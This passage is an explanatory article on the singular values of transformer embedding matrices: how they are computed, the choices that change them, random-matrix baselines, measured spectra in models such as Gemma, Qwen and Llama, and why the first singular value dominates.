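# Singular values of transformer input embeddings and what the leading and trailing singular vectors represent

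## What is an embedding matrix, and what are its singular values?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. It computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it first converts each token into a vector by looking it up in a table called the embedding matrix. Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Even a small model's embedding matrix holds tens of millions of numbers, too many to inspect one by one. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method from linear algebra, describes the matrix as a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the vectors in the matrix extend along it. Researchers use the singular values to judge how much of the available space a vocabulary occupies, and the directions to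 look for what a model has stored about its tokens.

### From text to vectors and back

A tokeniser, a program separate from the model, first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *LLM Basics*, an introductory post, uses the example of "The cat went up the stairs." with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The tokeniser splits this sentence into seven tokens, six words and a full stop, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary, so " the" becomes 5 and " stairs" becomes 16745. A token usually includes the space before the word, and " the" and " The" have separate entries because tokens are case-sensitive. The tokeniser splits rarer words into parts, so " Pickle" might become " P" followed by "ickle". Vocabularies of that generation had about 50,000 entries. Newer ones are larger. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*,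 lists 151,936 tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 201,088 for GPT-OSS-120B and 256,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

A token's number is only an index, so tokens 5 and 6 may have nothing in common. The embedding matrix, written W_E, has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns. The model replaces token 5 with row 5, a vector of d numbers. For OPT-125m, d is 768; for Miyashita's three models, it is between 1,536 and 2,880. The matrix entries start out random, and training adjusts them along with every other weight in the model. Some papers use one column per token instead, including *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that is the source of much of the terminology below. Transposing the matrix in this way leaves its singular values unchanged and swaps the two sets of singular vectors.

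The row returned by the lookup becomes the first content of the residual stream, a running vector of d numbers at each token position. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the output of all the layers so far. The stream's coordinate axes therefore have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single column of W_E need not mean anything on its own, so meaningful directions have to be found some other way. SVD is one way to find them, and its singular values stay the same under any such rotation.

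Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's d coordinates, divides by their spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, a common alternative, leaves out the subtraction. Both remove the vector's overall length, so doubling a vector leaves the layer's input almost unchanged. Elhage and colleagues point out that LayerNorm's subtraction is equivalent to deleting one dimension, and that the learned weights can be folded into the next matrix. An embedding's length still matters somewhat, because it sets how large the embedding is relative to what later layers add to it.

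The unembedding matrix, W_U, comes at the end of the model and also has one row per token. The model computes the dot product of each row with the normalized final vector at a position. The results are the logits, one score per token, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, to show why W_U should not simply undo W_E. Such a model can only guess the next token from the current one. The best it can do is store which tokens tend to follow which, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama" rather than back to "Barack".

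Many models nevertheless use the same learned matrix for both jobs, a design known as tied embeddings. Press and Wolf introduced it in 2017, and it saves a large share of the parameters in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the two matrices hold 73.4% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, which does not tie them, but only about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Whether a model ties its embeddings depends largely on its size. Qwen3 ties them up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied, while GPT-2 and Gemma are tied, as are Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Tying does not seem to hurt small models. In *onóna* (2026), a model of 142 million parameters with a separate output matrix finished training with a prediction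 error 0.009 nats higher than the tied version's.

A spectrum is the full list of a matrix's singular values, and which matrix a published spectrum describes depends on whether the model's input and output embeddings are tied. A tied model has one spectrum for both input and output, while an untied model has two, which can differ a lot. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal, or unrelated in direction. Part of this mismatch is only a difference in orientation. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between the two matrices of an untied OLMo-1B, where 1 would mean identical directions. The similarity rose to 0.440 with the best possible rotation and to 0.574 with the best linear map of any kind.

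They also found that a tied W_E resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. After a linear alignment, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B scored 0.719 against the untied run's output matrix and 0.525 against its input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which could have affected the scores, but comparing a tied GPT-Neo with an untied Pythia gave the same ordering. Miyashita's results concern the output matrix, so they apply directly to input embeddings only in tied models such as Gemma.

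### The decomposition

The SVD writes the embedding matrix as a product of three matrices:

W_E = U S Vᵀ

The V here is a matrix and has nothing to do with the vocabulary size, for which the literature unfortunately uses the same letter. Since a vocabulary has many more tokens than the model has dimensions, there are d singular values, and the factors have these roles:

- The columns of V are the right singular vectors v_1, v_2, …, v_d. They are directions in embedding space, each of length 1 and each perpendicular to all the others.
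- S has the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. None is negative.
- The columns of U are the left singular vectors. Each one is a list with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the squares of its scores add up to 1.

Put together, they rebuild any token's embedding from its scores. If u_i(t) is the score of token t in the i-th left singular vector, then the embedding of t is

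w_t = σ_1 u_1(t) v_1 + σ_2 u_2(t) v_2 + … + σ_d u_d(t) v_d

Token t has position σ_i u_i(t) along direction v_i. The scores u_i(t) give the tokens' relative positions on that direction, and the singular value σ_i sets the scale. Researchers usually interpret a direction by sorting the tokens by their scores in the corresponding column of U. The sign of the scores is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged, so "high" and "low" have no meaning by themselves. When two singular values are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane that their two directions span, and any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in that plane is equally valid.

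Squaring the positions and adding them up over the whole vocabulary gives the most useful reading of a singular value:

σ_i² = the sum, over all tokens t, of (w_t · v_i)²

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses this identity for an output matrix and notes that it counts every token equally, so the token " the" contributes one row, as does a fragment that appears once in a billion words. The direction v_1 maximizes this sum. Each later direction maximizes it among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, ending with v_d, along which the sum is smallest.

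The squared singular values sum to the total squared length of all the embeddings, so each direction holds a share of that total, such as 5% or 50%. Removing some of the directions from the table produces a squared error equal to the sum of their σ_i². This error measures the change in the table's entries, not how much worse the model then predicts text. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions that its rows span. As *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) states for a general table of N vectors, the rank cannot exceed the smaller of N and d.

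The singular values of W_E and W_U are defined by the same algebra but play different roles in the model. The model multiplies W_U by the final vector. If that vector points along v_i, every token's logit is σ_i times its score, as Miyashita explains, so the singular value is a gain (an amplification factor) applied whenever the model runs. With W_E, the model only looks up rows. The singular values of W_E summarise where those rows lie, but the forward computation never multiplies by them.

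### An example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and an embedding space of two dimensions, with the words chosen only to make the two classes visible:

| Token | Embedding | Score in u_1 | Score in u_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ran | (3, −1) | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| dog | (3, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| sat | (3, −1) | 1/2 | −1/2 |

We can compute the singular values by hand from the 2 × 2 matrix W_EᵀW_E, whose entries are the dot products of W_E's columns. The first column's dot product with itself is 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, the second's is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the dot product of the two columns is 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0. Because the off-diagonal entries are zero, the singular directions are the two axes, and the singular values are √36 = 6 and √4 = 2. As a check, the four embeddings each have squared length 10, for a total of 40, which equals the sum of the squared singular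 values, 36 + 4.

The horizontal direction has singular value 6 and holds 90% of the squared length. It is the direction of the average embedding, (3, 0), and all four tokens have the same score on it, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The nouns and verbs differ only along the vertical direction, which has singular value 2 and holds the remaining 10%.

The larger singular value can also correspond to the difference between the classes. If the tokens sit at (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3), the singular values are again 6 and 2, but the 6 now corresponds to the difference and the 2 to the average. The singular vectors are therefore needed to tell what each value refers to.

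Singular value decomposition works like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, except that PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average row from every row. According to *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026), the right singular vectors of a centred table with n rows are the principal components, and σ_i² divided by n − 1 is the variance along the i-th component. Without centring, the singular values measure distance from the origin rather than spread around the average. *SVD-Prune* (2026) decomposes uncentred vectors for pieces of images, so it uses the term "spectral energy" instead of "variance".

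Subtracting the average (3, 0) from the four original embeddings gives (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1), whose singular values are 2 and 0. The vertical direction now ranks first instead of last, with its singular value unchanged, and the horizontal direction's singular value has dropped to zero. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which centring removes the top uncentred direction if it coincides with the direction of the average, and every other direction moves up one place. In that paper's datasets, the two directions very nearly coincide. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls the belief that they coincide whenever the average is large a "folk theorem", and examines when it fails.

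The zero in the centred spectrum came from the subtraction. In the model, every token still has a 3 in its first coordinate, and the layers receive that 3 and may depend on it. Centring would be harmless on the output side, because adding the same vector to every row of W_U shifts all the logits by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* centres its matrix before decomposing it for this reason. Adding the same vector to every row of W_E, however, changes the model's input at every position, so the choice to centre an input matrix affects the result. Centring also differs from the subtraction inside LayerNorm, which uses the mean over the coordinates of one vector, while centring uses the mean of each coordinate over all the tokens.

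### Three matrices whose values share a name

In papers, "singular values of the input embeddings" and similar phrases can refer to three different matrices. Two contain embeddings and the third contains derivatives. They are easy to confuse because all three have singular directions in the same d-dimensional space.

**The vocabulary matrix** is W_E itself, and later references are to this matrix unless another is named. It is part of the model and does not depend on any prompt. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) decomposes this matrix for GPT-2, where it has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) does so for a range of language models. A near-zero singular value of this matrix means that no token's embedding has much of a component along the corresponding direction or, if the matrix was centred, that all tokens have nearly the same component.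 The model may still use that direction. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings in wide models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, and they think of the rest as free space where later layers can store information.

**The prompt matrix** stacks the embeddings of the tokens in one text, with one row per position, so a repeated token gives a repeated row. A prompt of n tokens gives at most n non-zero singular values, and fewer if a token occurs twice. With five tokens in a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,091 directions have a singular value of zero simply because the prompt is short. In the toy vocabulary, the prompt "cat dog" has two identical rows and singular values of 4.47 and 0, while "cat ran" has singular values of 4.24 and 1.41. A near-zero value means that this text's embeddings have almost no component in that direction, though another text's might.

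In a long text, common tokens appear many times in the prompt matrix, which affects its singular values. Suppose all the embeddings had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other. Every singular value of the vocabulary matrix would then be 1. The singular values of the prompt matrix would instead be the square roots of the token counts, so they would depend only on token frequency. For example, a text containing one token 100 times, another 25 times and a third once would have singular values 10, 5 and 1.

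*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) makes the same point using the stable rank, which is the total squared length divided by σ_1². It measures how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix. For a table that only records which token is at each position, the stable rank is 1 divided by the relative frequency of the most common token. In the example, that is 126/100, or 1.26, even though three directions are present. The paper also shows that randomly initialised embeddings behave similarly, so a low stable rank at the input to the first layer need not reflect anything the model has learned.

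Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this effect in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*. They draw tokens at random from a power law, where the k-th most common token has probability proportional to k^(−α), and derive that the leading singular values of the resulting matrix fall off as k^(−α/2). They call this the spectrum of the "input token embeddings". Their proof assumes that embeddings have equal length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and a large shared average like the one in the four-token example would break that assumption. Their experiments measure matrices inside GPT-2's feed-forward layers, not W_E. The result describes the statistics of text passing through a table, and it would hold even if the singular values of the vocabulary matrix did not decay at all.

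**The Jacobian** J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in the embedding at one position of a fixed prompt. Its singular values are gains, meaning that a small step of length ε along the right singular vector v_i moves the output by about σ_i ε along the matching left singular vector. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the right singular vectors as the directions that the model reads and the left ones as the output directions that the Jacobian writes. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) decomposes a modified Jacobian for each token of the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", and the left singular vectors translate into tokens related to bridges and the local geography.

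A Jacobian changes with the prompt, the position, and the choice of output, which may be the logits or the final vector before them. A near-zero singular value means that, for that prompt, a small change of the embedding along the corresponding direction hardly changes the output. It does not measure whether any token's embedding extends in that direction. In the toy vocabulary, if the rest of the model multiplies the second coordinate by 100 and discards the first, the Jacobian has singular values of 100 in the vertical direction and 0 in the horizontal direction. W_E has 2 and 6 for the same directions, so the two matrices rank them in opposite order.

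Papers do not always distinguish the two. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports a spectrum for the prompt "The capital of France is" and describes it as representing "typical input embeddings", but it is the spectrum of a Jacobian. It cannot be the spectrum of a matrix of the prompt's embeddings, because the 50th singular value is 31.1 and a matrix of half a dozen embeddings has at most six nonzero singular values.

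## How are the singular values computed, and how far do they spread in trained models?

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the singular values of W_E in minutes, without running the model on any text. Miyashita does this for the output matrix in five lines of code, and the same code works for the input matrix. But researchers prepare the matrix in different ways before decomposing it, which can substantially change the largest and smallest singular values.

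### The computation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Load the embedding matrix and convert its entries to float32 or float64, number formats with about 7 and 16 significant digits.
2. Centre or rescale the matrix, if the question calls for it.
3. Decompose it, either with a library's SVD routine or through the smaller matrix W_EᵀW_E.
4. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest, and put the singular vectors in the same order.

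The conversion matters because developers usually release weights in shorter formats. Of the thirteen embedding matrices whose formats Quemy (2026) lists in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, six use float16 and five use bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Converting them prevents further rounding errors during the decomposition but can't restore the lost digits. Rounding to bfloat16 changes an entry by up to 0.4%. If these errors behave like independent noise, they would raise a singular value of exactly zero to roughly 0.2% of a typical one, so a bfloat16 release can't show whether a value below that level was originally zero.

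Miyashita calls PyTorch's SVD routine on the float32 matrix, with a setting that limits the output to d left singular vectors. Without this setting, the output for Gemma-2-2B would have to include a 256,000 by 256,000 matrix, with over 65 billion entries.

The other route, used earlier for the four-token example, goes through W_EᵀW_E, which has only d rows and d columns. Substituting W_E = U S Vᵀ gives

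W_EᵀW_E = V S² Vᵀ

because UᵀU is the identity. The eigenvectors of this small matrix are therefore the right singular vectors of W_E, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The matrix is also a sum of one term per token, so a program can read the table in blocks instead of holding all of it in memory. The left singular vectors then follow from u_i = W_E v_i / σ_i, for any σ_i above zero.

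Weilun Xu uses this method in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, with float64. Float32 would be risky for the small values because a singular value 10,000 times smaller than the largest has a square 100 million times smaller, which is beyond float32's precision.

### Choices that change the numbers

Centring can change the largest value more than any other common choice. Xu and *How Does Attention Help?* centre their matrices, while Miyashita decomposes the matrix as it stands. We can work out how much difference this makes. If m is the average embedding, centring replaces W_EᵀW_E with W_EᵀW_E − V m mᵀ, where V is here the vocabulary size. Subtracting a single term of this kind can lower each singular value, but never below the next value in the original list:

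σ_i ≥ (i-th value after centring) ≥ σ_(i+1)

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita's two largest singular values are 135.43 and 22.88, so the largest value after centring could be anywhere between them. Most of the other values are close together, so centring can hardly change them. The smallest value has no other value below it to limit its fall, so it can drop to zero, as it did in the four-token example.

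Researchers often fold the weights of the final normalization step into the output matrix W_U by multiplying each column j by the learned weight γ_j, which leaves the logits unchanged. Cancedda (2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*) and Xu both decompose the folded matrix, whereas Miyashita uses the raw one.

These models don't normalize embeddings between the lookup and the residual stream, so the raw table is the natural choice for W_E. Folding in the first layer's normalization weights would show only what that layer reads. A tied model has a single spectrum unless γ is folded into the output side, in which case the published values no longer describe W_E exactly.

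Unused rows affect the spectrum less. Many tables have more rows than the tokeniser has tokens, often because developers round the number up for efficiency. Quemy counts 271 such rows among the 151,936 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and none in GPT-2 or Gemma-4-31B. GLM-4.7 has 187, along with 128 all-zero rows. Each σ_i² is a sum over rows, so all-zero rows add nothing to an uncentred spectrum, and deleting any other row can lower singular values but not raise them. Padding rows usually make up well under 1% of a table, so they would need unusually large norms to change the spectrum much. Xu leaves them in.

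Some models also multiply every embedding by a constant after the lookup. Gemma models use √d, which is 48 for Gemma-2-2B, so the largest singular value of 409.66 in the stored table corresponds to about 19,660 in the residual stream. This scaling doesn't change the ratios between singular values, which are usually better for comparing models because the overall scale of the weights differs so much between them.

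### Directions with nearly equal singular values

Two pairs of singular vectors with the same singular value σ contribute σ(u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ) to the matrix. Rotating v_1 and v_2 within their plane, and u_1 and u_2 by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged, so the matrix determines the two planes but not the individual vectors within them.

Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Consider two directions whose squared singular values are 100 and 99, so that the singular values are 10 and 9.95. In the coordinates of these directions, W_EᵀW_E has 100 and 99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now let a slight change to the weights put a small number e in the off-diagonal positions. The singular directions rotate by an angle θ given by

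tan 2θ = 2e / (100 − 99)

With e = 0.5, the directions rotate by 22.5 degrees, so each new direction is a substantial mixture of the old two. If the squared values had been 100 and 50, the same change would have rotated the directions by only 0.6 degrees.

The first direction of Gemma-2-2B is well determined because its singular value is almost four times the second. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the second to twentieth values fall from 22.88 to 14.31, with an average gap of less than 0.5. The gaps are usually much smaller deeper in a spectrum, where hundreds of values crowd together. A small update to the weights can greatly change the sorted token list for a single direction there, so it would be a mistake to treat that direction as a unit that the model uses.

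For this reason, researchers often work with bands of directions. Cancedda and Xu both use twenty bands, each containing 5% of the directions. Any rotation within a band leaves the band's subspace unchanged, so the component of a vector inside that subspace is well defined even when the individual directions are not. The edge of a band can still fall between two nearly equal singular values. In each of Xu's ten models, the largest value in the bottom band is within 0.3% of the value just outside it, so which directions belong to the last 5% is partly arbitrary.

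### What a random matrix would give

A spread of singular values only means something in comparison with what chance would produce. The usual baseline is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use it to look for learned structure in transformers. If the entries of a V by d matrix have mean zero and standard deviation s, then nearly all of its singular values lie between two edges:

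σ_− = s(√V − √d) and σ_+ = s(√V + √d)

Between the edges, the density of singular values is

p(σ) = √((σ_+² − σ²)(σ² − σ_−²)) / (π d s² σ)

GPT-2's embedding table has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and its entries start with a standard deviation of 0.02. The square roots of the dimensions are 224.2 and 27.7, so before training the singular values range from about 0.02 × (224.2 − 27.7) = 3.93 to about 0.02 × (224.2 + 27.7) = 5.04, and the largest is only 1.28 times the smallest.

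The range is this narrow because the table is so tall. Along any fixed direction, σ² would be a sum of 50,257 squared random coordinates, one per token. This sum averages about 20.1, which corresponds to a singular value of 4.48. The decomposition picks out the directions with the largest and smallest sums, but with about 65 tokens per dimension, the sums vary little between directions. In a square matrix, V = d puts the lower edge at zero, so a tiny singular value is unremarkable in a square attention matrix but would need an explanation in W_E.

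Staats and colleagues interpret singular values outside the predicted range as signs of learning. In the attention and feed-forward matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the singular vectors for these values tended to line up with the directions along which the layer's inputs vary most, while vectors for values inside the range mostly did not. They fitted s to each trained matrix rather than using the initial value of s, because some of the Llama matrices were strongly regularised during training.

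The same reasoning is harder to apply to embeddings because the simple law assumes that all entries have the same variance. A trained table can have larger entries in some columns than in others, and this alone widens the spectrum. *How Does Attention Help?* uses a generalised version of the law that allows for unequal and correlated columns. In the centred GPT-2 table, it finds about 10 to 30 large values above a flatter bulk that the generalised law fits closely, and concludes that the table is well described as a few signal directions plus noise.

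The close fit is weak evidence that the bulk is noise. The generalised law takes a covariance matrix as input, and the paper estimates this matrix from the embedding table itself. With 65 rows per column, random sampling changes the spectrum only slightly, so the law should produce a spectrum close to that of the input matrix whether or not the bulk is noise. The separate group of large values is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on this fit.

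### Measured spectra

The table below lists measurements for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS from Miyashita, for Llama 2 from Cancedda, and for GPT-2 from *How Does Attention Help?*. The last column gives the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a random matrix of the same shape.

| Matrix | Tied? | σ_1 | σ_2 | σ_1/σ_2 | Rest of the spectrum | σ_1/σ_d if random |
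|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, W_U | Yes | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | About 32 at the 20th value | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, W_U | Very likely | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 14.31 at the 20th value | 1.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, W_U | No | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 5.07 at the 20th value | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, W_U | No | – | – | One value far above the rest | Long tail that drops only at the very end | 2.33 |
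| Llama 2 13B, W_E | No | – | – | About 2 | Similar, but with more large values at the start | 2.33 |
| GPT-2, W_E (centred) | Yes | – | – | – | About 10 to 30 values above a flatter bulk | 1.28 |

Most of these spectra come from output matrices, so they describe W_E only in models that tie the input and output matrices. Qwen2.5-1.5B very likely ties them, since Quemy lists the 0.5-billion-parameter version as tied and *Probability Signature* (2025) reports the same for the 3-billion-parameter version. GPT-OSS-120B has two separate matrices, so its output spectrum is weak evidence about its W_E.

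In Llama 2 13B, the output matrix has one dominant singular value, while the largest singular value of the input matrix is only about twice the second. Using the output spectrum to describe W_E would overestimate how strongly a single direction dominates the input matrix.

The singular values of all three models Miyashita analysed spread much further than those of a random matrix. The first value is about 13 times the twentieth in Gemma, 9.5 times in Qwen and 4.3 times in GPT-OSS, whereas in a random matrix of any of these shapes, the largest value would be less than 1.3 times the smallest. Part of the first value reflects the average embedding, since Miyashita doesn't centre the embeddings, but the later values also fall faster than they would in a random matrix. In Gemma, for example, the second value is more than three times the twentieth.

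The Gemma spectrum has only slight steps, though Miyashita describes it as "stepwise", with groups of values at 107 to 74, 61 to 44 and 41 to 32. The values at the edges of these groups all lie within 9% of a smooth curve in which the k-th value is proportional to k^(−0.53). Only the first value is clearly off the curve, at more than twice the predicted size. Miyashita suggests that the steps could make the model's output easier to control, but does not test this. Miyashita also suggests that Google built the structure in deliberately, but labels this as speculation.

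Less is known about newer open-weight models. Quemy's audit includes Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-4.7 and Gemma-4-31B, but it measures the lengths and spacing of the embedding rows, not the singular values. Random tables with the shapes it lists for these five models would have ratios between 1.33 and 1.62. The models' weights are public, so anyone with enough computer memory could compute the real ratios. Outsiders can't decompose the embedding matrices of closed models, because those matrices aren't public.

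### Is the bottom of the spectrum near zero?

The smallest singular values in trained models seem to be moderately small rather than close to zero, although most of the evidence again comes from output matrices. *AdaDecode* (2025) decomposed the output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the smallest of its 4,096 singular values was 1.45. The paper takes this as a sign that the matrix's full rank is not due to "randomness or noise".

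A smallest singular value above zero shows that the table extends in every direction, but it isn't evidence of learned structure, because a tall random matrix also has full rank by default. A random matrix of the same shape, with entries of standard deviation 0.02, would have a smallest singular value of about 5.9.

Xu measured ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 families. The mean squared singular value in the bottom band, the smallest 5% of values, is 0.31 to 0.41 times the mean over all directions. Values in this band are therefore typically 56% to 64% as large as the overall root-mean-square value. In a random matrix of Llama-3.1-8B's shape, almost no value would fall below 82% of that level. Training has therefore pushed the bottom band lower than it would be in a random matrix, but only by a modest factor.

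The exceptions are the Qwen models, with three near-zero singular values in Qwen3-1.7B and two in Qwen3-8B. Xu traces these to a few coordinates where the folded normalization weight is close to zero. Qwen3-1.7B uses the same learned table for input and output, but the input lookup does not apply the final normalization weights, so these values are not evidence that W_E has near-zero singular values.

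The best available evidence for an untied W_E comes from Llama 2 13B. Cancedda describes its input spectrum as similar to its output spectrum, with a decline only at the very end. GPT-2 may be less typical, since its last few singular values drop more sharply.

### Summarising a spectrum in one number

A common summary is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses to a meaningful extent. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, use the standard definition. First divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, giving shares p_1, p_2, …, p_d that add up to 1. The effective rank is then

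exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It equals d if all singular values are the same and 1 if only one of them is above zero. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the result by d, so their values are fractions of the maximum.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) instead defines effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that together hold 99% of the total squared length. A third measure, stable rank, is the total squared length divided by σ_1². *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) avoids stable rank because one large singular value can keep it close to 1 even when many directions are active.

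In an invented spectrum loosely modelled on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first singular value is 135 and the remaining 1,535 are all 15. The entropy-based effective rank is about 1,524 out of a possible 1,536, and the 99% rule gives 1,520, but the stable rank is only 20. Depending on the measure, a paper could describe this matrix as using nearly all of its dimensions or only a small part of them. If the average embedding caused the large first value, centring would change the stable rank far more than the other two measures.

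The condition number measures the spread as the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, σ_1/σ_d. It is 9 for the invented spectrum and about 1.28 for GPT-2's table before training. It depends only on these two singular values, which are the most sensitive to centring and folding. *The Secret is in the Spectra* (2020), which compares embeddings across languages, warns that the smallest value may capture only noise, so it also defines an effective condition number. This replaces σ_d with the singular value whose position in the list equals the effective rank.

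Quemy estimates the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, which reflects how complicated the arrangement of the tokens is within the space they occupy. None of the previous measures capture this. For example, a curved line can pass through all three dimensions of a room, but its intrinsic dimension is one. The estimates are based on the distances between each token and its nearest neighbours, and they rise from 27 to 122 for Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

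Quemy shows that this rise comes from a cluster of very short embeddings, which become the nearest neighbours of most other tokens. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings lowers the estimates to between 10 and 17 for every model size. Singular values are much less sensitive to short embeddings, because an embedding of half the usual length contributes only a quarter of the usual squared length.

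### How the spectrum changes in training

A model's embedding spectrum starts out close to the Marchenko-Pastur law, and several studies suggest that much of the departure from it happens early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked every row of the output matrix through 32 checkpoints in each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia, they found that the main reorganisation happened between roughly steps 500 and 1,600 of 143,000 (0.4% to 1.1% of training). Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became readable from the rows in the same period.

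The average row and the overall scale of the matrix also grow during training. He and colleagues remove both before comparing checkpoints, so their result describes how the tokens are arranged relative to each other, not the raw singular values. The timing also depends on the optimiser. In 31-million-parameter models, raising only the output matrix's learning rate made that matrix develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss.

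*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the weight matrices of GPT-2 and LLaMA models at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. The similarity rapidly approaches 1 for the list of singular values but rises gradually for the weights. The paper concludes that the shape of the spectrum settles long before the weights do.

Cosine similarity is a lenient test, though, because singular values are never negative and both lists are sorted from largest to smallest. A completely flat spectrum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the invented Qwen-like spectrum above, even though the flat one has no dominant direction and the other has a very strong one. The first few values could therefore change a lot while the similarity stays near 1, so the finding is stronger evidence that the bulk of the spectrum settles early than that the largest values do.

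*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that many linguistic features peak very early, but that individual embeddings keep changing well after about 15% of training. It identifies token frequency as a main factor in how they change.

One concern has been that the spectrum might collapse late in training. Small Pythia models, with up to 160 million parameters, get worse near the end of training. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Godey and colleagues linked this decline in 2024 to a low rank in the output matrix. Pythia-14M is consistent with that explanation, since its effective rank drops sharply just as its loss starts to rise.

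Kulkarni and colleagues then trained their own 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same configuration, apart from a different arrangement of the attention layers. Its loss did not rise, and its effective rank did not collapse. Another version, trained with a smaller batch size and less data, ended up with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise either. Low rank alone therefore can't explain the decline in Pythia, although a sudden drop in rank may still be a symptom of the cause.

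In their full set of 108 small models, training settings strongly influenced the output spectrum. Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and weakening it gave a much lower effective rank. Models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum, so two spectra are hard to compare unless the models were trained similarly. Severe collapse did have one practical drawback, in that the most collapsed models lost more accuracy when the researchers compressed the weights to fewer bits.

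These results may not carry over to an untied W_E, because training updates the two matrices differently. At every position in the training text, the prediction error adjusts the output rows of all tokens, pulling the correct token's row towards the model's final vector and pushing the others away. An untied input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. Quemy suggests this could explain why the three tied tables in the study lack the cluster of very short rows that most untied ones have.

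In the two Pythia models that Quemy checked, even the shortest tenth of the embedding rows had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with their initial values. If part of the spectrum in those tables is noise-like, meaning close to the Marchenko-Pastur law, it would therefore have to come from training and not from rarely updated rows that stayed near their random starting points.

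## Why is the first singular value so much larger than the rest?

The first singular value is about four times the second in Gemma-2-2B's output matrix and about six times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B's, while the later values fall off fairly smoothly. Such a gap usually arises because the token vectors have a nonzero mean. Even a short mean vector produces a large singular value when tens of thousands of rows share it.

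### How an average becomes a singular value

Let m be the average row of W_E, and let x be a list of V numbers that all equal 1/√V, so that x has length 1. Multiplying W_Eᵀ by x adds up the rows, which gives V m, and divides the sum by √V. Therefore

W_Eᵀx = √V m

σ_1 ≥ |W_Eᵀx| = √V |m|

The second line holds because σ_1 is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

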